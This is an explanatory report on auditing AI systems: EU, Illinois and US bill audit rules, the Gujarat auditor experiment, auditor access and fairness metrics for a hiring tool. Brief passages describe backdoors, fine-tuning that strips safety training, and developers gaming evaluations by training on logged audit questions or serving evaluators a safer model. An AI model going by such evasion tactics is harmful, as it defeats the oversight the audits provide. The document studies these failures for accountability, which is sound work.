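B's tool is in the second group, so B will sign a declaration that the tool meets the requirements and attach the CE mark itself. A developer of face-recognition software that has no standard to apply must go to an outside examiner, because nobody can yet say in detail what compliance looks like. Oddly, B can still assess its own tool, even though it may have no standard to apply either. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other uses in the second group, but for now those developers assess themselves.

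The market surveillance authority usually checks AI systems after they are sold, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that a separate authority may do so in some areas, such as financial institutions and law enforcement. For example, a financial regulator that already knows a bank well could check the bank's credit-scoring system.

New York City, by contrast, requires an independent audit of hiring tools like B's, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. Self-assessment seems a reasonable way to save money when customers would notice a product's faults, but less so for hiring, where C may be happy with a tool that treats applicants unfairly.

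### Private auditors, and the trouble with choosing your own

A notified body is already a kind of private auditor under public supervision. It is often a private company, and the developer usually chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar but more demanding arrangement for frontier developers, with both companies and non-profits doing the audits. They argue that governments alone can't provide all the expertise and speed needed, and that companies in other industries have a mixed record of checking their own work.

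Brundage and colleagues propose that an "auditor of auditors" supervise these firms, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from the industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that already test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in who gets this work, though they are asking for strict supervision of organisations like their own.

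When private auditing fails, it is usually because the auditor is too lenient. If a company picks its auditor each year, an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. Stein and colleagues list this as the typical weakness of company-selected auditors. They suggest that auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to do good work, because that body decides whether to hire them again.

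A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this matters. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent technical staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

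Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This was modest compared with the differences between plants, but the researchers had changed only the audit.

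The experiment introduced these changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. AI audits are also harder to re-check. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether A's safety team has enough authority. Even so, there is little reason to think auditors of AI companies would be less tempted to please a client than auditors of dye factories, especially when a frontier developer can pay much more.

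### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

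The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially misleading statements about any of this. The text of the Act limits the audit to Section 10, although Cooley and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) both describe it as covering compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor would look at the developer's procedure for handling incidents, which the framework must describe, but wouldn't have to find out whether the developer had reported every incident to the state.

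The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority
- the methods and the kinds of information that the auditor used
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
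- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them.

The independence rules bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules would stop A from hiring a firm that owns A's shares, but A could still replace an auditor it found too thorough, since it chooses again each year. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports can become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit. A developer who takes that warning seriously has a reason to prefer an auditor who finds little or describes the findings vaguely.

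Levi and colleagues report that a developer that skips the audit would face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading laboratories it is a far smaller share. Developers will probably comply more to avoid embarrassment than to avoid the penalty.

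Technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, objected that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replies that companies have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage people to develop the expertise. This answers the complaint about timing fairly well but is less convincing about standards. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and a firm that audits A in early 2028 may have to decide for itself what those are. The centre suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

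### Following a plan and having a good plan

Illinois requires auditors to check whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether following it would keep people safe.

Suppose A's framework says that A will ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons and release the model if it refuses at least 45. The auditor finds that A asked all 50 and that the model refused 46, so A has complied. But the questions might have been too easy to reveal a dangerous model, or the four answers might have contained what an attacker needed. An auditor of compliance can notice these problems and may mention them in the recommendations, but they don't change the result. An auditor of adequacy would have to decide whether 50 questions of this kind can detect a dangerous model, and whether 45 refusals are enough.

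Checking compliance is still worthwhile. A laboratory racing a competitor may be tempted to skip a test it promised to run, and an outsider who reads the records could catch it. Auditors can also do this now. The NYU centre defends the Illinois audit partly because it is modest, given that experts still dispute how to measure safety.

A compliance audit alone also rewards vague promises. The centre quotes a published framework in which the company says it "may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that the company had broken this promise, since it would be true whatever the company did. If A promises 50 questions and a competitor promises "appropriate testing", only A can fail the audit. The Act requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but doesn't set a minimum standard for most of them. The centre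 wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks.

### The two checks in the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House, which isn't law, would require two kinds of check. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly compliance audit under rules that closely follow the Illinois text. A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed auditor to continually assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safety measures are adequate.

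The licensed auditor would decide how often to report, but would have to report at least every six months. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording first. If the auditor later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a model turned out to have new capabilities, it would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. The Under Secretary of Commerce could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer had made the recommended changes, or follow up an incident.

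Under the bill, safety measures are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. An auditor would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Nobody has an accepted method for doing this, and it is arguably a decision for elected officials. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. An auditor who approves of a developer's work, or who wants to keep the developer as a client, could probably use it to justify a favourable conclusion.

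Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on conflicts of interest, including reports on auditors' sources of money and checks on the ties of their staff and leaders. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date and prescribe corrections, its subcontractors, and its people's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels would advise on particular risks.

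The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an auditor that:

- submitted a materially misleading plan, or departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- lost its independence from the industry
- used methods that new technology had made obsolete
- failed to meet its other obligations under the bill
- verified models that turned out not to have acceptable safety measures

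An auditor could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. This gives auditors a strong reason to report problems, the opposite of the incentive in Gujarat's old system. But an auditor worried about its licence could list every imaginable weakness in each report, and the regulator would then have to work out which ones mattered. The threat of revocation also matters more because the bill would shield licensed auditors from most lawsuits.

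These rules cover only the adequacy assessment. The firm that does the yearly compliance audit would not need a licence, so a developer that is large but not very large might never deal with a licensed auditor.

Another problem is that there may be no licensed auditors to hire. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first auditor with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, or if the Under Secretary delayed licensing, these developers would have no adequacy assessment. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the number and independence of licensed auditors.

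Auditors would also have very few clients, since only very large developers would need this assessment. "Independence from the artificial intelligence industry" is hard to maintain when the industry is the only customer. An auditor with three clients could lose a third of its income by displeasing one.

### What these laws take from Gujarat

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment | EU notified body |
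|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer chooses among licensed auditors | No, the developer usually chooses |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No, but the fee can't depend on the result | No, but the fee can't depend on the result | No | No, the developer pays |
| Independent re-checks | Not required | Not required | The government can order a repeat | Market surveillance authorities can examine the product later |
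| Reward for accuracy | No | No | No, but a missed failure can cost the licence | No, but poor work can cost the designation |

None of these arrangements assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central pool, the two changes that stopped clients from choosing their auditors and paying them directly. The FRONTIER bill comes closest to adopting re-checks, although it doesn't require a different auditor to do them. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, also makes the platforms pay for them.

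A central pool wouldn't be difficult to set up. Illinois will charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, which Levi and colleagues report will be divided among them pro rata. The state could collect auditors' fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Fully random assignment would be harder, because there are few competent auditors and some may have conflicts of interest with a particular developer, but a regulator could still draw at random from those who are qualified and have no conflict.

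### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

The two companies have been more willing to accept outside audits than much of their industry, and both endorsed the Illinois bill while the trade groups opposed it. They had less to fear from the bill than those groups' arguments might suggest, because they already publish safety frameworks and would choose their own auditors.

Anthropic's position and the FRONTIER bill differ on licensing. Anthropic's October draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. There are reasonable arguments for this. Licensing rules take time to write, and small specialist groups might not survive the application process. A government that has already restricted models under unpublished criteria could also use licences to keep out auditors it dislikes. Accreditation by a body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce that last risk, because the government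 would approve the standards without choosing the auditors.

If auditors needed neither a licence nor accreditation, however, no authority could bar a lenient one from the work. A developer could hire the most lenient firm it found, and that firm's other clients would have little reason to complain.

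## Getting access to the system and the evidence

Even an independent auditor can miss a serious problem if the developer gives it too little access. Outside evaluators of the leading models have often had only "black-box" access, meaning they can send the system inputs and read its outputs but can't look inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than this. It also calls for auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret a finding of no problems without knowing what the auditor could examine.

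### What each level of access can answer

An auditor who can only query a system can find out how it responds to particular inputs, such as whether B's tool ranks a CV differently under another name. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues note, for example, that queries are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only on a particular input.

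A model's reasoning and internal state can help to show why it gave an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this text doesn't always reveal bias, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, screen CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple set-up. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and didn't reveal the bias.

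In another test, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Some CVs listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. A gap in how a model treated these CVs could come from race or from the colleges' prestige, and the two are hard to separate using queries alone. In models whose internals they could edit, the researchers found the pattern of internal values associated with race and moved it to a neutral midpoint while the model read each CV. The gap shrank significantly, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college, although the researchers acknowledge that other causes may have contributed.

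An auditor with access to the weights can retrain a model to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back. A model may refuse to help with a weapon because its developer trained it to refuse, even though the knowledge is still there. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such safety measures. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or if someone might steal them.

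Training data and internal documents help explain where a problem came from and what the developer knew about it. Casper and colleagues mention audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal documents also let outsiders check a developer's claims. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. With the full internal reports, METR could have checked this itself.

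Logs of real use show what happened after release, including whether people are using the same system the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change how a system behaves without changing the model itself, by altering its instructions, filters or tools, or by sending some users to another model. In the CV case, C's logs could also show which applicants the recruiters looked at.

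Interviews can explain why people did what the logs record. If nobody at C opened a CV below rank 20, the log wouldn't show whether the recruiters ran out of time or a manager told them to stop there. At A, an auditor could ask the safety staff whether they have ever managed to delay a release and compare their answers with the written policy.

These levels aren't strictly cumulative, since an auditor can read a company's documents without using its model. Thorough audits combine them and cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting a few weeks or months and relying mainly on queries costs $300,000 to $600,000. In such an audit, the auditors accept most of what the company says without checking it. An audit lasting several months, with partial access to the model's internals, would cost $1 million or more. It could catch sloppy work or a company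 that reports only its best results, but it could still miss long-running concealment. Catching most concealment would take years of full access and several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought this would be very difficult at best.

Developers can also limit an audit by allowing little time for it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In that time evaluators can run tests that already exist but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. (A longer period has its own drawback, because the developer may change the model before release and leave the evaluators with results for an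 old version.)

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying how deep it should be. Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update, but that a much more capable model would require access to at least some of its internals.

### The European Commission's access to general-purpose models

The European Commission can demand much more than private evaluators usually get. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the information it has already requested isn't enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the detailed rules.

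Under Article 2 of this regulation, the Commission must specify what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer can't spoil the tests with a slow connection. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can access. For example, if A's researchers have a version of the model without safety filters, the Commission can ask for that version when the evaluation requires it. A may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

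Article 3 deals with the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint. To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the developer, or with any other AI developer, over at least the previous 12 months

A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. This is probably necessary because many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how by working with developers, but the Commission has to decide how much past work is too much. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and maintain security protocols. The developer can object to an expert and give reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if it seriously doubts the expert's independence or the expert's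 security measures fail.

Article 4 lets the Commission recruit experts through an open call and keep a standing list, from which it can choose without a new selection procedure. The list would help when the Commission needs to examine a model quickly. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

### Keeping the tests from the developer

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a developer to turn off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Normally an evaluator's questions go to the developer's servers, where staff could read them. If the developer saw 500 questions about one family of viruses, it could train the model to refuse those questions but still give the same information to anyone who worded them differently. Casper and colleagues warn that developers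 who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Even if a developer doesn't intend to cheat, audit questions in the logs could end up in the next model's training data. The model could then do well on them without being any safer. Leaked questions would also be less useful for auditing other companies.

If the logs are switched off while an outside expert is working with A's weights, A may not notice a theft. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected and which files they opened, to protect against leaks. Articles 2 to 4 don't say who should keep this record when A can't. The Commission could keep it and open it only if someone suspected a leak, which would protect both the tests and the weights.

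Even if the questions were hidden, A would know that an evaluation was taking place because it would know which account belongs to the Commission. It could then connect that account to a more cautious model than the public gets. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the two models' outputs to check that the models are the same.

### Access under the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill would also give auditors a right of access but leave developers more control over the conditions. Both the auditor who checks compliance and the licensed auditor who judges adequacy could have access to the records, systems, staff and unredacted documents they reasonably need. However, the U.S. House of Representatives text treats the two auditors differently on security.

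A developer could let the compliance auditor read material only on the developer's premises, and could restrict taking notes or making copies. The bill doesn't say that these restrictions must be narrow. With a licensed auditor, the developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The licensed auditor's report would also have to describe any material limit on the auditor's access, so the government would find out if a developer had let it test only the public version of a model. The compliance auditor would have to describe what it reviewed but not what the developer had withheld. Congress could easily extend the duty to report access limits to compliance auditors, and should, because an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to support a detailed finding.

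Neither access clause prevents a developer from watching the tests. This is a significant gap because a licensed auditor would assess the same developer repeatedly and would probably reuse some questions.

The bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General obtain the licensed auditor's unredacted report and supporting materials. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy, and the bill exempts the material held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

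### National authorities and high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities, such as the one that will supervise B's tool, full access to a developer's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, as far as the authorities' work requires. It also applies the EU's general market surveillance powers to deployers. These powers include unannounced on-site inspections under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), so inspectors could visit C as well as B.

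The authority can get source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the legal requirements, and if checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. These conditions don't apply when the Commission asks for the source code of a general-purpose model.

An auditor may not learn much from the source code of a product like B's. The code might only combine a CV with some instructions, send them to A's model and display the resulting score. If the model favours certain applicants, the cause could be in A's weights, which Article 74 doesn't mention.

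The European Commission's *Article 75* offers a partial solution. If an authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about A's model, and it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant, but this procedure doesn't give the authority a right to test A's model itself.

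The July amendment gave the AI Office new powers over tools it supervises itself, such as one that A built on its own model. The Office can order a company to explain its system and preserve documents, and can appoint outside auditors to help (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law).

Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating discrimination, can request documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

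### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deep access, but some have argued for giving them very little. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Giving auditors access to a system could expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out parts of the model's design. An auditor who works for several laboratories could also carry know-how from one to another, even by accident. Companies handle similar problems during mergers with "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Developers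 can also require confidentiality agreements and give auditors temporary accounts that open only the files they need. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, but auditors rarely need to take a copy away. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, run the auditor's analysis and return only the results. Auditors could first develop the analysis on a mock model. If they need more freedom, they can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities.

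However, a developer can more easily watch tests that run on its own computers. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could in principle hide the weights from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For now, on-site work seems more realistic for a full-sized model.

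Personal data is a bigger concern at C, whose records contain thousands of CVs. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. C could also remove names and addresses before handing over the records, but not every sign of sex, age or ethnicity, because the auditor needs these to compare groups.

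These are all good reasons to control where and how auditors work. They are much weaker reasons for restricting auditors to queries.

### Why an audit of B's tool needs evidence from A, B and C

Suppose B tests its hiring tool with a generic job description and finds no bias. C then adds a description of its company culture and asks for only the top 10% of applicants. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, details like these were enough to make an apparently fair model biased. B could therefore report its results honestly and still sell C a tool that discriminates.

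An auditor who wanted to find out what had happened would need evidence from all three companies:

| Question | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking depend on race or sex in C's actual use? | The tool, with C's job descriptions and settings | B and C |
| Does the bias come from B's instructions or from the underlying model? | B's instructions, and the model running with and without them | A and B |
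| Did the model change during the period? | Dates and details of updates | A |
| Did the recruiters follow the ranking? | Records of which CVs they opened and whom they invited, plus interviews | C |

The auditor needs C's settings to test the same tool that ranked the applicants, and B's instructions to tell whether rewording them would fix the bias. Evidence from A matters most if the bias persists whatever B tries. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias to 2.5% or less by editing models' internal values, which B can't do if it only sends queries to A's model.

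An authority can request B's documents and inspect C's offices, but B may not have the information the authority needs, and A may refuse to provide it. The authority would then have to go through the AI Office and might wait another 30 days, during which C could keep using the tool.

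## Turning ethical requirements into tests with pass marks

An auditor with full access at A, B and C still needs to know which results count as a failure. The instruction "make sure the tool is fair" doesn't specify this, so somebody has to find the legal duty behind fairness, restate it as a claim that an observer could show to be true or false, choose a test for it, and set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

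In the CV case, the value might be that women and men deserve an equal chance of a job. Article 10 of the AI Act will require B to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. An observable claim would be that women and men advance to interview at similar rates, which an auditor can test by counting them in C's records. The pass mark might be that the lower rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one. This claim is narrower than the value, because C could invite enough women to pass while still overlooking better-qualified women.

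The table shows the same steps applied to six values for the CV tool. Most of the pass marks are invented examples, because the AI Act sets no numerical limits for hiring tools. The last row assumes that B adds a chatbot that advises applicants.

| Value | EU legal duty | Claim that someone can check | Test | Example of a pass mark | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Look for harmful bias in the data and correct it (AI Act, Article 10) | Women and men advance at similar rates | Compare selection rates in C's records | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | Measured |
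| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and declare it (Article 15) | The tool agrees with expert recruiters as often as B declares | Experts rate a sample of CVs without seeing the ranking | The figure B has declared | Measured, using experts' judgement |
| Privacy | Process personal data lawfully and securely (GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | The tool doesn't reveal one applicant's details to another user | Plant invented details and try to extract them | Nothing recovered in 1,000 attempts | Leaks measured; consent and deletion checked in documents |
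| Transparency | Give deployers clear instructions (Article 13) | C's recruiters know what a score means and when not to trust it | Read the instructions and question the recruiters | Nine in ten recruiters answer correctly | Mostly documents and interviews |
| Human oversight | Let people understand and overrule the system (Article 14) | Recruiters notice bad rankings and change them | Plant wrongly ranked CVs, then interview the recruiters | Recruiters catch eight of ten planted errors | Partly measured; authority and workload checked in interviews |
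| Freedom from manipulation | Don't distort people's decisions by manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm (Article 5) | The chatbot doesn't trick suitable applicants into withdrawing | Compare applicants who use it with others who get neutral information | No more withdrawals among suitable applicants | Effect measured; purpose checked in documents and interviews |

Documents and interviews matter most for assessing transparency and human oversight, because logs don't show why recruiters followed a ranking. But recruiters may not want to admit in interviews that they follow the tool blindly.

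Testing for manipulation is hard for a different reason. Under Article 5, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, a technique can be illegal if either its objective or its effect is to distort behaviour. B's design documents might reveal the objective, and an experiment can measure the effect. But even a large effect wouldn't prove manipulation, since honest advice also changes people's minds.

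Verma and colleagues list the lack of standardised tools and metrics as one of the main obstacles to auditing AI. Two auditors can test the same claim in different ways and disagree about whether the tool has passed. This happens even with discrimination, which is probably the easiest of these values to put into numbers.

### The impact ratio in the hiring case

Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to C, and 80 of the women and 180 of the men advance to interview. The selection rates are 20% for women and 30% for men. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 0.67. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating.

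These applicants are a sample of the people C might screen with the tool. Another thousand similar applicants would give a different ratio by chance, so the auditor should calculate a range. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/80 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600), or about 0.118. Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.26. The 95% interval runs from 0.67 divided by 1.26 to 0.67 multiplied by 1.26, or about 0.53 to 0.84.

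This interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between women and men. But it includes 0.8, so although the auditor can report that this group of applicants fell below the four-fifths mark, they can't conclude that C's selection process would pass or fail in the long run.

With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 0.62 to 0.72. All of it is below 0.8, so the auditor can conclude that the process itself falls short. This does not show why, and it does not show that anyone has broken the law, because an employer may be able to justify a selection method that predicts who will do the job well.

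Whoever sets the pass mark should also decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. If C had to prove that its ratio was above 0.8, it would fail with a thousand applicants even if 27% of the women had advanced. The ratio would be 0.9, but its confidence interval would begin at about 0.73. If the auditor had to prove that the ratio was below 0.8, small employers would almost never fail. A sensible compromise would be to require more data by a fixed date.

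The ratio also leaves out a lot. C could raise it to 0.8 by inviting 16 more women chosen at random, or by turning away 30 of the men it had invited, which would help no women. The ratio for women as a whole can reach 0.8 while the ratio for older women falls short. It counts only people who applied, so it misses women put off by the job advertisement.

The impact ratio can even hide large differences in rejection rates. If a first screening let through 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio would be 0.91, a comfortable pass, even though the tool rejected women at ten times the rate of men.

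The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, and bias audits under New York City's hiring-tool law report the ratio that the rule uses. The guidelines are now losing federal support. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that their approach to unequal outcomes conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. According to *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, by the law firm NT Lakis, the government's personnel office then dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July.

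The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent its own withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the withdrawal wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Title VII would also remain in force, but employers would have less reason to treat 0.8 as a limit.

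*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does not prescribe an 80% rule for general-purpose models like A's, because fairness depends on context. It proposes that companies like A disclose whom they supply and study how their design choices affect fairness later on, while companies closer to the users test for unfairness in the actual setting. This division is reasonable, but no numerical limit protects an applicant until somebody sets one for B or C.

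### Equal error rates and calibration

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool judged applicants correctly. If C could find out which applicants would do the job well, an auditor could compare the tool's mistakes in two groups.

A tool has equal error rates if it rejects the same share of suitable applicants in both groups and advances the same share of unsuitable ones. A tool is calibrated if applicants with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to. For example, if 70% of the women with a certain score turn out to be suitable, so do 70% of the men with that score. When the tool only sorts people into "advance" and "reject", calibration requires that the share of suitable applicants among those advanced be the same in both groups, and likewise among those rejected.

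Both requirements sound fair, but they can conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them are suitable. In this example, each group has 100 applicants, and the tool advances 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Suitable applicants whom the tool advances | 40 | 16 |
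| Unsuitable applicants whom the tool advances | 10 | 16 |
| Share of advanced applicants who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The tool's error rates are equal for both groups, but it isn't calibrated. A recruiter who trusts its recommendations will be right four times out of five for group X and only half the time for group Y. After a few months, the recruiter might start to doubt anyone from group Y.

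B could try to fix this by making the tool stricter with group Y. To raise the share to 80% while still advancing the 16 suitable applicants, the tool could advance only 4 unsuitable ones. It would then advance 5% of the unsuitable applicants in group Y and 20% of those in group X, so the error rates would no longer be equal. The impact ratio would also fall from 0.64 to 0.40.

The same problem arises beyond this example. The odds that an applicant who advances is suitable equal the odds in the whole group, multiplied by the share of suitable applicants who advance and divided by the share of unsuitable applicants who do. With equal error rates, the multiplier is the same for both groups (here 80% divided by 20%, or 4). Multiplying by 4 turns Group X's odds of 50 to 50 into 4 to 1, and Group Y's odds of 20 to 80 into 1 to 1. A tool can have equal error rates and full calibration only if the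 base rates are equal or it makes no mistakes.

A more accurate tool can still reduce the conflict. If it advanced 95% of suitable applicants and 2% of unsuitable ones, about 98% of those advanced in group X would be suitable, compared with about 92% in group Y. So an auditor shouldn't accept the conflict between measures as an excuse for a poor tool.

The base rates may also be wrong. C will probably use managers' ratings to determine who was suitable, and it will have ratings only for the people it hired. If the managers underrate group Y, the recorded base rate for Y will be too low, and a tool that looks calibrated against those records will underrate Y too.

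### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose between measures like these when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave outside journalists unusual access to the model. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes how it analysed Smart Check using tests that the city ran on its own data.

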